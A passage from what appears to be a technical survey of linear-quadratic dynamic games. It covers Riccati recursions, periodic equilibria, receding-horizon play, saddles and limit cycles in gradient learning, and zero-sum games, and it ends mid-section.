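Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour study the recursion for any number of players and any state dimension. They assume that every Qᵢ is positive definite and that the linear system for the gains always has exactly one solution. They prove that, under these assumptions, the fixed points of the recursion are exactly the stationary (constant-gain) feedback equilibria of the infinite-horizon game.

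Every equilibrium is a fixed point because the coupled Riccati equations are simply the recursion with the same matrices on both sides. To see that every fixed point is an equilibrium, rewrite the fixed-point condition as

Pᵢ − ĀᵀPᵢĀ = Qᵢ + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ

The right-hand side is positive definite, so xᵀPᵢx falls at every step until the state reaches zero, and the closed loop is stable. By the standard theorem, each player's gain is then a best reply to the others'.

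A finite game can therefore reproduce any stationary equilibrium. If its terminal costs are the equilibrium's matrices Pᵢ, the recursion starts at a fixed point and stays there, so the game has the equilibrium gains at every step, whatever its length. As Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour point out, choosing these terminal costs requires knowing the equilibrium beforehand, and equilibria are often hard to compute.

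For some equilibria the terminal costs must also be exact. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour illustrate this with the a = 5 game, changed so that player 2's own effort costs twice as much (R₂ = 2). The scalar formulas give its three equilibria:

| Gains of players 1 and 2 | Costs of players 1 and 2 | Total cost | Effect on nearby terminal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.700 and 0.104 | 24.0 and 1.06 | 25.1 | Attracts |
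| 2.208 and 2.458 | 6.6 and 14.7 | 21.3 | Saddle |
| 0.224 and 4.571 | 1.1 and 44.7 | 45.8 | Attracts |

Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour ran the recursion from a grid of a million pairs of terminal costs. Every run converged to an equilibrium, and the grid splits into two regions, one for each attracting equilibrium. The recursion reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on the boundary between these regions, because an error across the boundary grows by about two thirds at every step. The saddle has the lowest total cost of the equilibria, so a long finite game with roughly chosen terminal costs will miss the best one for the group.

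### Why scalar games in continuous time always converge

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation that runs backwards from the end of the game. *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* (Weeren, Schumacher and Engwerda, 1999) analyses the scalar two-player case and shows that the limit depends strongly on the terminal values. *Coordination in Hierarchical Control* (Weeren, 1995) gives a full proof that the solution converges to an equilibrium from any positive terminal weights.

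Let s be the time left until the end, and let κᵢ be player i's gain in units where bᵢ = 1. The equations are

dκ₁/ds = 2aκ₁ + σ₁ − κ₁² − 2κ₁κ₂

dκ₂/ds = 2aκ₂ + σ₂ − κ₂² − 2κ₁κ₂

Suppose σ₁ and σ₂ are positive. When κ₁ = 0, its rate of change is σ₁, so κ₁ cannot become negative, and the same holds for κ₂. Neither gain can grow without limit, because the term −κᵢ² eventually dominates. We still have to rule out the pair cycling forever.

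Weeren excludes loops with Bendixson's criterion. For a flow in the plane, a loop cannot lie in a region where the divergence keeps one sign. Here the divergence is 4(a − κ₁ − κ₂), which changes sign only on the line κ₁ + κ₂ = a, so a loop would have to cross this line at least twice, in opposite directions. On the line, the rates of change of κ₁ and κ₂ are σ₁ + κ₁² and σ₂ + κ₂². Both are positive, so the flow always crosses in the same direction and no loop exists. Every bounded path must therefore settle at an equilibrium.

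The eigenvalues of the linearised equations at an equilibrium are 2(a − κ₁ − κ₂) ± 2√(κ₁κ₂). They are always real, so the path cannot spiral into or out of an equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, it attracts every path. If there are three distinct ones, two attract and one is a saddle. In Weeren's example with σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.2, the number of equilibria rises from one to three as a increases past about 0.638. At a = 1, the attracting equilibria have gains of about (1.925, 0.102) and (0.139, 1.832), and the saddle has gains of about (0.712, 0.820).

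Weeren applies the result to Tabellini's model of public debt, in which a fiscal authority sets the deficit and a monetary authority creates money. Each authority dislikes debt and has its own policy target. When the model has several equilibria, the weights the two authorities put on debt at the final date determine the outcome, even if that date is far away. For open-loop equilibria, by contrast, Weeren proves that under some conditions the equilibrium of a finite game converges to a single limit as the horizon grows.

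One could argue that the natural choice of terminal costs is zero. Cartigny and Michel (2002) do so in *On the Selection of one Feedback Nash Equilibrium in Discounted Linear-Quadratic Games*, where they interpret an infinite game as a finite one whose end is very distant. For two players with a scalar state in continuous time, they prove that the equilibria of the finite games with zero terminal costs converge to one particular equilibrium of the infinite game as the horizon grows. If the players differ only in the cost of effort, the player with the lower cost works harder in this equilibrium. The same happens in the discrete-time example with R₂ = 2, where the recursion from zero terminal costs converges to the equilibrium in which player 1 does nearly all the work.

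This rule is least reliable for identical players. Zero terminal costs then lead to the equal equilibrium, but if there are three equilibria, the equal one is a saddle, and slightly unequal terminal costs lead away from it. Cartigny and Michel reply that perturbing the terminal costs this way amounts to adding an end-of-game penalty, which the finite games they have in mind do not contain. One sentence in their discussion reverses the two cases, calling the equilibrium stable for identical players and a saddle for different ones, but their calculations and the rest of the discussion agree with this account.

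Bendixson's criterion applies only to continuous flows in the plane. In discrete time the point jumps, so it can return to an earlier position without tracing a loop. The criterion also does not apply to games with three players, or with two players and a two-coordinate state, because these have more than two unknowns even in continuous time.

### Cycles and periodic equilibria

The recursion has a cycle of length L when it visits L different sets of matrices in turn and then returns to the first. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour prove that any such cycle gives a Nash equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. The equilibrium gains change from step to step and repeat every L steps, even though the dynamics and costs are constant. They knew of no earlier work that identified such periodic equilibria in LQ games with constant matrices.

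The proof extends the argument for fixed points. Over one full cycle, xᵀPᵢx falls by the sum of player i's costs for the state and its own actions. This sum is positive unless the state is zero, so the state converges to zero. Each player also faces a one-player regulator problem whose matrix A₋ᵢ varies periodically. This problem has a unique periodic solution under the same kind of conditions as the ordinary regulator. The matrices in the cycle are that solution, so no player can gain by deviating.

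The theorem does not show that cycles exist, and Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour say that they could not prove this. A small variation on the hand-solved game does provide an example. Let the state have two coordinates, let both players act on both coordinates, set all weights to the identity, and take

A = [0 5; 5 0]

Without control, the two coordinates swap places and grow fivefold at every step. If we relabel the coordinates at every second step, the swap disappears and the game becomes two independent copies of the scalar game with a = 5. In one equilibrium of the two copies, each player does nearly all the work on one of them. In the original coordinates the copies change places at every step, so the gains at one step are

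K₁ = [0 4.582; 0.218 0] and K₂ = [0 0.218; 4.582 0]

and at the next step the players exchange these two matrices. The cost matrices alternate as well. Player 1's is diagonal with entries 22.9 and 1.09, in one order and then the other. The recursion reaches this cycle if, for instance, player 1's only terminal weight is 0.01 on the first coordinate and player 2's is 0.01 on the second.

This proves that periodic equilibria exist, but only in a very symmetric game. Simulations by Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour provide evidence on how often they occur. For various numbers of players N and state dimensions n, they drew the matrices and terminal costs at random, ran the recursion, and recorded whether it converged to an equilibrium, converged to a cycle, or did neither. Their text reports 10,000 games for each combination of N and n, but the figure's caption reports 100,000.

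With a scalar state, the recursion always converged to an equilibrium, but it did so less often as the state dimension grew. It converged to a cycle relatively often, and a non-negligible share of runs stayed bounded without converging to either. Among 1,000 games with cycles generated for each case, longer cycles were rarer, and cycle length hardly depended on the number of players or the state dimension.

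In one game with three players and a two-dimensional state, the gains were still oscillating without a pattern after 1,000 steps of the recursion. Gradient descent found an equilibrium of the same game, but that equilibrium is unstable under the recursion. The game might have no equilibrium that attracts the recursion, or it might have one that the recursion does not reach from the chosen terminal costs. Either way, the existence of an equilibrium does not imply that long finite games approach it.

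Another random game, with four players and a three-coordinate state, produced a cycle of length five. At one of the five steps, the closed-loop matrix has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) of 3.2. If the players used that step's policy at every step, the state would grow more than threefold per step in the long run, but using the five policies in turn brings it to zero.

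Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour present only numerical evidence for these cycles. A recursion that drifts very slowly, or takes very long to settle, can look periodic even over a long run. To prove that a particular game has a cycle, one would have to solve the algebraic equations that define the cycle.

### Conditions that ensure convergence

Huang and colleagues prove convergence from zero terminal costs for the games that pass their test of small norms. They consider all sets of symmetric matrices Pᵢ between zero and M times the identity, where M is the bound from their uniqueness result, 2q/(1 − ‖A‖²) when players pay for the state directly. One round of the recursion keeps the matrices within this set and multiplies the distance between any two points of the set by at most

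ρ = ‖A‖ + (1 − ‖A‖)/10

Since ‖A‖ is below 1, ρ is also below 1. The recursion started from zero therefore converges to the only fixed point in the set, and after k rounds the error in each Pᵢ is at most Mρᵏ.

The guaranteed speed depends mainly on ‖A‖. For one family of games with ‖A‖ at most 0.6, Huang and colleagues obtain ρ = 0.64, so the error bound shrinks tenfold about every five steps. In an example with ‖A‖ = 0.95, ρ is 0.955 and a tenfold reduction takes about 50 steps.

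The test excludes the hand-solved game with a = 5 and most games in which the choice of terminal costs matters in practice. A game can fail the test and still converge, as a numerical example by Huang and colleagues does.

### Players who replan over a moving window

In receding-horizon play, each player solves the T-step game from the current state, takes only the first action, and then solves a new T-step game at the next step. With one player, this is called model predictive control. Engineers use this approach because it can respond to disturbances and handle limits on states and actions.

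Without such limits, the first gain of a T-step LQ game does not depend on the state, so players who replan always use the same gain, the one the recursion gives after T steps. If the recursion converges, a long window brings the players close to an equilibrium, and their terminal costs determine which one.

If the recursion converges to a cycle, players who replan use one policy from the cycle repeatedly instead of following the periodic equilibrium, and the window length determines which one. In the example with a cycle of length five, at least one of every five consecutive long window lengths makes the state grow. In the two-coordinate cycle above, either policy used alone keeps the state stable, but the players are not in equilibrium, because each could lower its cost by changing its gain.

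Under the conditions of Huang and colleagues, replanning is safe. Each player may choose its own window, unknown to the others, and the system is stable whatever the windows are. If T is the shortest window, each player's actual cost over the infinite game differs from its cost at the limiting equilibrium by at most

M‖x(0)‖²ρᵀ, where T is an exponent

(Huang and colleagues put a factor ½ in front of all costs, which halves the bound.) Players can compute this bound before the game starts, without knowing the equilibrium. In the family with ρ = 0.64, where M is below 0.8, players starting from a state of length 1 need a window of 15 steps to keep the error to at most 0.001.

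Huang and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not need small norms. If the recursion from zero is well defined and converges, and the norm of the limiting closed-loop matrix is below 1, then replanning stabilises the system once the shortest window is long enough. The costs again converge to the equilibrium costs, but the theorem gives no explicit window length.

Short windows can lead to instability. Huang and colleagues simulated a four-player game that fails their test. They gave each of the first three players a window of 5 or 200 steps and varied player 4's window from 2 to 400. Of the 1,596 combinations, only the one with windows of 5, 5, 5 and 2 was unstable, with a spectral radius of 1.026. The theorems do not cover this game's costs, because its players track fixed, nonzero targets.

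Looking further ahead sometimes raised player 4's cost. When the other three used windows of 5 steps, its cost was 198 with a window of 6 and 1,752 with a window of 400, compared with 1,016 at the limiting equilibrium. With windows of 5, 5, 5 and 6, all four players had lower costs than at the equilibrium. This is possible because a Nash equilibrium need not be efficient, and players who plan over short windows are not playing best replies to the others' actual long-run behaviour. Huang and colleagues have no general conditions for when this improvement occurs.

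Terminal costs taken from a known equilibrium can also make replanning reliable. Benenati and Grammatico do this for feedback equilibria by giving each player its equilibrium cost matrix Pᵢ as the terminal cost. Each player also assumes that the others will use their equilibrium gains after the first step. The equilibrium actions then solve the planning problem for every state and window length, so replanning can reproduce the infinite-horizon equilibrium.

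Fixing the predicted gains also makes the plan less sensitive to errors in the terminal costs. At the equal equilibrium of the hand-solved game, a difference between the players' errors grows by 62 per cent per step in the full recursion, so a longer window makes the result worse. If each player instead takes the other's later gains as fixed, it solves a one-player problem for the rest of the window, and each step shrinks a small error in its terminal cost to about a tenth of its size.

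Benenati and Grammatico tested their method on a model of four linked power generators, where earlier work had found that planning without terminal costs was unstable. In runs from random starting states, adding the terminal costs generally increased the share in which the system settled. The system always settled when it started in a region where the equilibrium gains keep states and actions within their limits. The theorem does not apply outside that region, because a player might benefit from pushing the state to where an opponent's limits bind.

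Most other stability results for replanning concern open-loop plans. When actions and states are constrained, these results usually require extra structure, such as a potential game, in which one function tracks how each player's cost changes when that player alone deviates. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) uses this structure to handle bounded disturbances. Each player has a terminal cost from a Riccati equation and a terminal set in which its planned state must end. The potential then falls over time, much as the cost does in a one-player problem. The planned states converge to an equilibrium where the system can rest, and the actual states converge to a small region around it.

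## Proofs and simulations of gradient learning missing an equilibrium

In the hand-solved game, gradient play moves away from the equilibrium with the lowest total cost and settles at one of the other two. In some games with a two-dimensional state, the players' strategies circle an equilibrium indefinitely. The game Jacobian, a matrix of second derivatives, determines whether an equilibrium attracts gradient play.

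### The game Jacobian

Put all the players' gains into one list K of d numbers, and let ω(K) be the list of the players' gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own gain. Gradient play replaces K by K − ηω(K). For very small steps it follows the flow dK/ds = −ω(K), where s is learning time. The game Jacobian Dω is the d × d matrix of derivatives of ω. With two players it has four blocks:

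Dω = [∂²J₁/∂K₁², ∂²J₁/∂K₁∂K₂; ∂²J₂/∂K₂∂K₁, ∂²J₂/∂K₂²]

The top row contains second derivatives of player 1's cost, and the bottom row those of player 2's. If both rows came from a single function, the off-diagonal blocks would be transposes of each other, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, but in a general-sum game they come from different functions. At the unequal equilibria of the hand-solved game with a = 5, the off-diagonal entries, up to a common factor, are 23.8 and 1.1. The gradient of the player who does most of the controlling is therefore 21 times as sensitive to the other player's gain as the other player's gradient is to theirs.

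The lack of symmetry matters because it allows complex eigenvalues, which a real symmetric matrix can't have. In the hand-solved game, a small deviation shrinks along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and grows along one with a negative eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues add rotation, and the sign of their real part determines whether the deviation shrinks or grows. Gradient play in a game can therefore rotate around an equilibrium, unlike gradient descent near a minimum of a single function.

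An equilibrium attracts gradient play if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the players' gradients has a positive real part. No LQ equilibrium repels gradient play in every direction. Each player's gain minimises its own cost, so the Jacobian's diagonal blocks are positive definite. The eigenvalues therefore have a positive sum, and at least one has a positive real part. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) prove in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that, apart from degenerate cases, a Nash equilibrium of a smooth game is either attracting or a saddle.

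### Why almost every start misses a saddle

The 2019 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues extends this analysis to LQ games, where the older theorems don't apply directly because unstable gains give infinite costs. They assume that all Qᵢ and Rᵢ are positive definite, that the starting state varies in every direction, and that at least one player could stabilise the system alone. They also assume that the game has an equilibrium whose Jacobian has some eigenvalues with negative real parts and others with positive real parts. Then that equilibrium has a neighbourhood U in which the starting gains that lead gradient play to converge to it have zero volume, so players who draw their starting gains at random from U fail to converge to it with probability 1.

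The proof has three steps. First, ω is smooth wherever the closed loop is stable, so near the equilibrium some constant L bounds how fast ω changes.

Second, if every player's step size is below 1/L, the update never sends two different points to the same place. If it did, the difference between their steps would be as large as the distance between the points, but with these step sizes it is always smaller.

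The third step uses the stable manifold theorem. If ℓ eigenvalues have negative real parts, the points that stay close to the equilibrium forever lie on a surface of dimension d − ℓ, which has zero volume. Any starting point that converges to the equilibrium must reach this surface after some number of steps. Because the update has a smooth inverse, the set of starting points that reach the surface after exactly n steps also has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over all n. In the hand-solved game, the surface is the line k₁ = k₂.

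As printed, the proof covers only players whose gains stay inside U during learning. It can be extended to all stabilising initial gains, as long as no step makes the system unstable. The extension works because each entry of ω is a ratio of polynomials in the gains and the stabilising gains form one connected region, so the update can collapse volume only on a set of zero volume.

Two players who each control one coordinate can stabilise a system that neither could stabilise alone. The assumption that one player could do so alone is therefore not necessary for a stable closed loop, although Mazumdar and colleagues say it is. The argument doesn't need the assumption either, because it takes the equilibrium as given. Mazumdar and colleagues add that the result also holds for players with noisy but unbiased gradient estimates and shrinking step sizes.

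The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, because no equilibrium in them can be a saddle of this kind. For general-sum games, it does not show where the players' strategies go instead of the equilibrium.

### In scalar games the players reach another equilibrium

With two players, a scalar state and positive weights, the players always end up at some equilibrium if their steps are small enough. In rescaled units, the second derivative of a player's cost with respect to its own gain is

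∂²Jᵢ/∂kᵢ² = 2[(1 − c²)² − 4ckᵢ(1 − c²) + (σᵢ + kᵢ²)(1 + 3c²)]/(1 − c²)³

The bracket is a quadratic in kᵢ with no real roots, so the second derivative is positive at every stabilising pair of gains. The divergence of the gradient flow is minus the sum of the two second derivatives, so it is negative everywhere. Bendixson's criterion, which Weeren used for the Riccati recursion, therefore rules out closed orbits.

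The paths also can't leave the stable region or go to infinity. Near the edge of the region, the gradients push the closed-loop factor back inside, and when one gain is very large and the other very negative, the gap between them shrinks. Every path therefore ends at an equilibrium, and almost every path ends at an attracting one. The argument holds for any positive learning rates, since they only multiply the two terms of the divergence.

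This agrees with Salizzoni and Kamgarpour's finding, as Cavalagli and colleagues report it, that learning settles on one of the two outer equilibria when there are three.

For more players, the equilibrium conditions give the Jacobian a simple form. Up to a positive factor, every entry in row i equals kᵢ(1 + c²)/c, and the diagonal entry has an additional term:

hᵢ = c(σᵢ/kᵢ − kᵢ)

Rescaling the players' gains makes this matrix symmetric, so for any number of players its eigenvalues are real and gradient play cannot spiral near an equilibrium. Two gains satisfy each player's equilibrium condition. The larger one exceeds √σᵢ, and hᵢ is negative for each player who uses it. The rest of the matrix has rank one and can offset at most one of these negative terms, so an equilibrium in which two or more players use their larger gain is always a saddle.

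This excludes most equilibria of a very unstable system. Of the 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria, only the N in which exactly one player uses the larger gain attract gradient play. For the game with seven identical players and σ = 0.5, the counts are:

| Value of a | Equilibria | Equilibria that attract gradient play |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.87 to 4.96 | 15 | 8 |
| 4.96 to 5.41 | 57 | 8 |
| 5.41 to 5.47 | 127 | 8 |
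| Above 5.47 | 127 | 7 |

The eighth attracting equilibrium, where all players have equal gains, becomes a saddle at about a = 5.47. At a = 10, each attracting equilibrium has one player with a gain of about 9.58 and six with gains of about 0.05. Bendixson's criterion does not apply with three or more players, so these counts do not rule out cycles far from any equilibrium.

### Random games with a saddle

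When the state has two coordinates, the Jacobian can have complex eigenvalues, and a formula for it is hard to derive. Mazumdar and colleagues searched for saddles numerically. The 2018 paper had already reported that policy gradient avoids equilibria in a large number of LQ games. In the 2019 search, two players each have a single action, so each adjusts two numbers. The matrices are

B₁ = [1; 1], B₂ = [b; 1], Q₁ = [0.01 0; 0 1], Q₂ = [1 0; 0 q], R₁ = 0.01, R₂ = r

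For each choice of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed one equilibrium per game with Lyapunov iterations, which alternate between evaluating the current gains and updating them. They approximated the Jacobian at that equilibrium by automatic differentiation and checked the Jacobian's eigenvalues.

The share of games with a saddle at the computed equilibrium ranged from 0 to 25 per cent across settings. It was highest, at around 250 games in 1,000, when b = 0, q = 0.01 and r ≈ 0.35. With b = 0, player 2 cares mainly about the first coordinate, but its action enters only the second. At least 5 per cent of the games had a saddle there for every q and r tested with b = 0.

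In another set of tests they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5, with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, and found no saddles. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because all the tests include the setting b = 0, q = 0.01, r = 0.1, where the reported share would have to be both zero and at least 5 per cent. A small change in b should change the share only slightly, so different grid points don't explain the difference.

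Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that such games may be quite common. Their evidence covers only one family of matrices, with B₁, Q₁ and R₁ fixed, so it shows that saddles are easy to find but not how often they occur in LQ games generally.

### Limit cycles

The same paper simulates gradient play in two of these games, with b = 0, q = 0.147 and r = 0.01.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
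| A | [0.588 0.028; 0.570 0.056] | [0.511 0.064; 0.533 0.993] |
| Spectral radius of A | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| Eigenvalues of the Jacobian | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i |

The players started within a distance of 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. In both games they moved away and settled into a limit cycle, a loop that they repeated indefinitely. Different starting points led to the same loop. The gains averaged over time did not match the equilibrium gains, so averaging the players' policies would not recover the equilibrium.

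The negative real parts of the eigenvalues make the equilibrium unstable at any step size. Steps that are too large can also cause oscillation, but they aren't the cause here, because the largest eigenvalue would allow steps of up to about 0.18. In the first game, the fastest-growing deviation doubles in about 66 steps. In the second, the gains spiral outwards, and a deviation takes on the order of a thousand steps to double.

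The first game is stable without control. In a scalar game with positive weights, this stability would guarantee a unique equilibrium that attracts gradient play, but it doesn't guarantee attraction in a game with two coordinates.

Mazumdar and colleagues also found a limit cycle with three players when they added a player with B₃ = [0; 1], R₃ = 0.01 and Q₃ = ½Q₂ to the second game.

The result for each game also depends on the starting states. In the two simulated games, x(0) is [1; 1] or [1; 1.1] with equal probability. These vectors point in almost the same direction, so the average squared component of x(0) is about 1,800 times larger along one direction than along the perpendicular one.

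The choice of starting distribution changes the Jacobian but not the equilibria. Each player's gradient contains the factor S, which works like a separate learning rate for each direction of the state. Because S is positive definite, it cannot change the sign of the Jacobian's determinant, so an equilibrium with a negative determinant is a saddle for every starting distribution. Both simulated games have a positive determinant, so gradient play might converge to their equilibria if the starting states varied more evenly. The paper does not test this.

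### Missing one equilibrium or all of them

The avoidance theorem concerns one equilibrium at a time. To show that gradient play reaches no equilibrium from almost any starting point, we would have to find every equilibrium and show that each is a saddle. This is possible for scalar games, but in scalar games with two players at least one equilibrium always attracts gradient play, so the conclusion is false. For each of their games with a two-dimensional state, Mazumdar and colleagues computed one equilibrium and did not check for others.

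They nevertheless describe the 250 games as ones in which policy gradient avoids "the only stationary point of the dynamics". Their procedure does not establish that the stationary point is unique. The Lyapunov iterations come from Li and Gajic's 1995 chapter, which made a uniqueness claim that Engwerda refuted.

The search method also affects the measured share of saddles, because the iterations can miss the same equilibria as gradient play. In the hand-solved game with a = 5, a small gap between the players' gains near the equal equilibrium grows by 69 per cent per round if the players' new gains solve a joint system, and by 8 per cent if each player updates against the other's old gain. Unless the iterations start from exactly equal gains, they find one of the two attracting equilibria, and the game is counted as having no saddle.

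A game with several equilibria may thus be counted as unaffected even though it has a saddle, or as affected even though gradient play could reach another equilibrium. The reported range of 0 to 25 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of games that have a saddle or the share in which learning fails.

The simulated cycles are stronger evidence because they show directly that gradient play fails to converge from the starting points tested, however many equilibria the game has. Gradient play could still converge from a distant starting point to an equilibrium that nobody has computed.

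In scalar two-player games with three distinct equilibria, the determinant is negative at the middle equilibrium and positive at the outer two, so a saddle always comes with two attracting equilibria. The determinants in the two simulated games are positive, like that of a unique scalar equilibrium. This is consistent with each game having only one equilibrium, but doesn't prove it.

### Unequal learning rates

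Players who learn independently may use different step sizes. The avoidance theorem allows this, since it requires only that each step size be small. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies how these differences affect convergence in smooth games. Each player's step size multiplies that player's rows of the Jacobian, which can change how fast the players converge and the starting points from which they reach an equilibrium.

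In the hand-solved game, learning rates cannot change which equilibria attract, as long as the steps are small. The argument about larger gains extends this to any number of players with a scalar state, since it still works when each row of the Jacobian has its own positive factor. The rates can matter when a player adjusts several numbers. Consider a simple game without a state, in which player 1 chooses x and y, player 2 chooses z, and the costs are

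J₁ = ½x² + 0.05y² + z(x − 0.3y) and J₂ = ½z² + z(2x + 0.5y)

The only equilibrium is x = y = z = 0. With equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are about 2.38 and −0.14 ± 0.03i, so the players move away from it. If player 2 learns at a tenth of player 1's rate, the eigenvalues are about 1.18 and 0.009 ± 0.064i, and the players slowly spiral into it. Mazumdar and colleagues' simulations used a single step size, so they did not test whether different rates would have stopped the cycles.

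Chasnov and colleagues also bound how long convergence takes. Let α be the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part ½(Dω + Dωᵀ), and β the square of the largest factor by which Dω can stretch a vector, both taken as worst cases over a ball of radius r around the equilibrium. With a common step size of √α/β, the players get within a distance ε of the equilibrium after at most about

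2(β/α) log(r/ε) steps

The bound requires the symmetric part to be positive definite throughout the ball, which is stricter than requiring the equilibrium to attract. At the unequal equilibria of the hand-solved game, the symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue, so the bound doesn't apply even though both equilibria attract. The distance to the equilibrium can grow before it shrinks. If the player with the larger gain learns ten times more slowly than the other, the symmetric part becomes positive definite, and with small steps the distance falls from the start.

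Chasnov and colleagues observe that unequal learning rates tend to lead to points with a lower cost for the slower player, and suggest that learning slowly is an advantage. In the hand-solved game, which player benefits depends on where they start. If player 1 learns at half player 2's rate and both start with the same gain, slightly below the equal-equilibrium value of 2.338, both gains rise, but player 2's rises faster. Player 2 ends up supplying most of the control at a cost of 22.9, while player 1's cost is 1.09. If both start slightly above 2.338, both gains fall, player 2's falls faster, and the costs are reversed.

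### A penalty that removes the cycle

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, propose a correction and test it on an LQ game. Each player pays an additional penalty for departing from a reference policy uᵢ = −Ǩᵢx. The penalty at each step is

ρ xᵀ(Kᵢ − Ǩᵢ)ᵀRᵢ(Kᵢ − Ǩᵢ)x

The reference can be any set of gains that stabilises the system, and ρ sets how much it matters. At an equilibrium of the game with the penalty, each gain satisfies

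Kᵢ = [Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢĀ + ρǨᵢ]/(1 + ρ)

where Pᵢ now includes the cost of the penalty. This is a weighted average of the player's usual equilibrium formula and the reference gain. The penalty also adds a term to the Jacobian that is positive definite at the reference and grows with ρ. For large enough ρ this term dominates, so the new equilibrium attracts gradient play from nearby starts.

The new equilibrium is biased, in that it is generally not an equilibrium of the original game, and it approaches the reference as ρ grows. The guarantee for large ρ therefore implies that the players settle near the reference, but not necessarily near a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

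In the test, Li and colleagues reproduced a limit cycle of the kind Mazumdar and colleagues found. They computed one equilibrium with Lyapunov iterations and deliberately used a reference that differed from it. The gains cycled without the penalty but settled close to the computed equilibrium when ρ was 0.001 or more. Larger values of ρ moved the gains further from that equilibrium, so Li and colleagues recommend the smallest ρ that stops the cycle.

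The penalty weight ρ needed to make an equilibrium attract gradient play depends on the game. In the hand-solved game with a = 5, if the reference is the equal equilibrium itself, the penalty is zero there and so introduces no bias, but ρ must exceed about 0.69 for that equilibrium to attract gradient play.

The reference also influences which equilibrium the players reach, so they must agree on it beforehand. In the hand-solved game, the players could use it to choose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, but only if they already knew roughly where that equilibrium was. Li and colleagues tested a reference near the one equilibrium they had computed, so their test doesn't show what happens when a reference lies between several equilibria.

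## Convergence proofs for zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the coupled Riccati equations reduce to a single equation with at most one stabilising solution, and several learning methods provably converge to it. Engineers use such games to design robust controllers, with player 1 controlling the system and player 2 representing the worst-case disturbance.

### One Riccati equation instead of two

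Player 1 minimises, and player 2 maximises,

J = Σₜ [ x(t)ᵀQ x(t) + u₁(t)ᵀR₁u₁(t) − u₂(t)ᵀR₂u₂(t) ]

with Q, R₁ and R₂ positive definite. The minus sign makes player 2 pay for its own effort. Player 2's cost is −J, so if player 1's cost-to-go matrix is P, player 2's is −P, and only one unknown matrix remains. Write B = [B₁ B₂] for the two input matrices side by side. The equilibrium conditions become the generalised Riccati equation:

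P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB H⁻¹BᵀPA, with H = BᵀPB + [R₁ 0; 0 −R₂]

The gains K₁ and K₂, stacked vertically, equal H⁻¹BᵀPA. This is the regulator equation for one player who controls both actions, except that one action weight is negative.

The one-number regulator with A = B = Q = R = 1 had the solution P ≈ 1.618 and gain 0.618. If we add an opponent that can also push the state directly and has effort weight r = 4, the equation gives P ≈ 1.758, k₁ ≈ 0.758 and k₂ ≈ −0.190. Player 2's gain is negative because player 2 pushes the state away from zero, and player 1 responds with a larger gain than it used alone.

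Two different solutions cannot both be stabilising. If P and P′ solve the equation, with closed-loop matrices Ā and Ā′, then

P − P′ = Āᵀ(P − P′)Ā′

If both closed loops are stable, applying this identity repeatedly shrinks the right-hand side to zero, so P = P′. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) uses a version of this argument. The identity fails in a general-sum game because each player's equation contains the others' gains, which change from one equilibrium to the next.

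### When the solution is an equilibrium

A stabilising solution may still not be an equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, assume two conditions:

1. The equation has a minimal positive definite solution P, and R₂ − B₂ᵀPB₂ is positive definite.
2. At the equilibrium gain K₂, the matrix Q − K₂ᵀR₂K₂ is positive definite.

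The first condition limits player 2's power. An extra unit of action subtracts R₂ from player 2's payoff now and adds B₂ᵀPB₂ later by making the state larger. If B₂ᵀPB₂ exceeds R₂, player 2 can always do better with a larger action. In the one-number example, the condition holds exactly when r > 2. When r < 2, player 2 can drive the total to infinity against any gain that player 1 chooses.

This failure does not show up in the gradients. At r = 1.5, the pair k₁ ≈ 1.303 and k₂ ≈ −0.869 keeps the system stable, and both players' gradients are zero. But player 2 is at a minimum of the total it wants to maximise, so it would gain by moving k₂ in either direction. The earlier argument that stationary points are equilibria relied on positive state weights for both players, and player 2's state weight here is −Q. Condition 1 makes up for the missing assumption.

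The second condition prevents player 1 from gaining by letting the state diverge. Take A = 2, Q = 0.1, R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 10, with both players acting directly on the state. The equation gives P ≈ 3.465, k₁ ≈ 1.683 and k₂ ≈ −0.168, and condition 1 holds, but Q − R₂k₂² ≈ −0.183. If player 1 does nothing while player 2 keeps its gain, the state more than doubles at every step. The penalty on player 2's control exceeds the state penalty, so the total tends to minus infinity, the best possible result for player 1.

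The pair is therefore an equilibrium only if both players must keep the system stable, which is how Bu and colleagues define the game. Similarly, Cai and Cao (2023) report in *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness* that the constant gains from the minimal solution usually secure only the upper value, the lowest total that player 1 can guarantee, and are not a saddle point among all policies.

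### Nested gradient steps

For a fixed K₂, player 1's cost is not convex in K₁, for the same reason as in the one-player problem. Player 2's objective is also not concave in K₂ for a fixed K₁, so standard results on convex-concave games do not apply. Zhang and colleagues show that, under the two conditions above, a stabilising stationary point with a positive definite cost matrix is still the equilibrium. Their proof follows the one-player argument, with the generalised Riccati equation in place of the ordinary one.

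To reach the equilibrium, their nested-gradient method treats the players differently:

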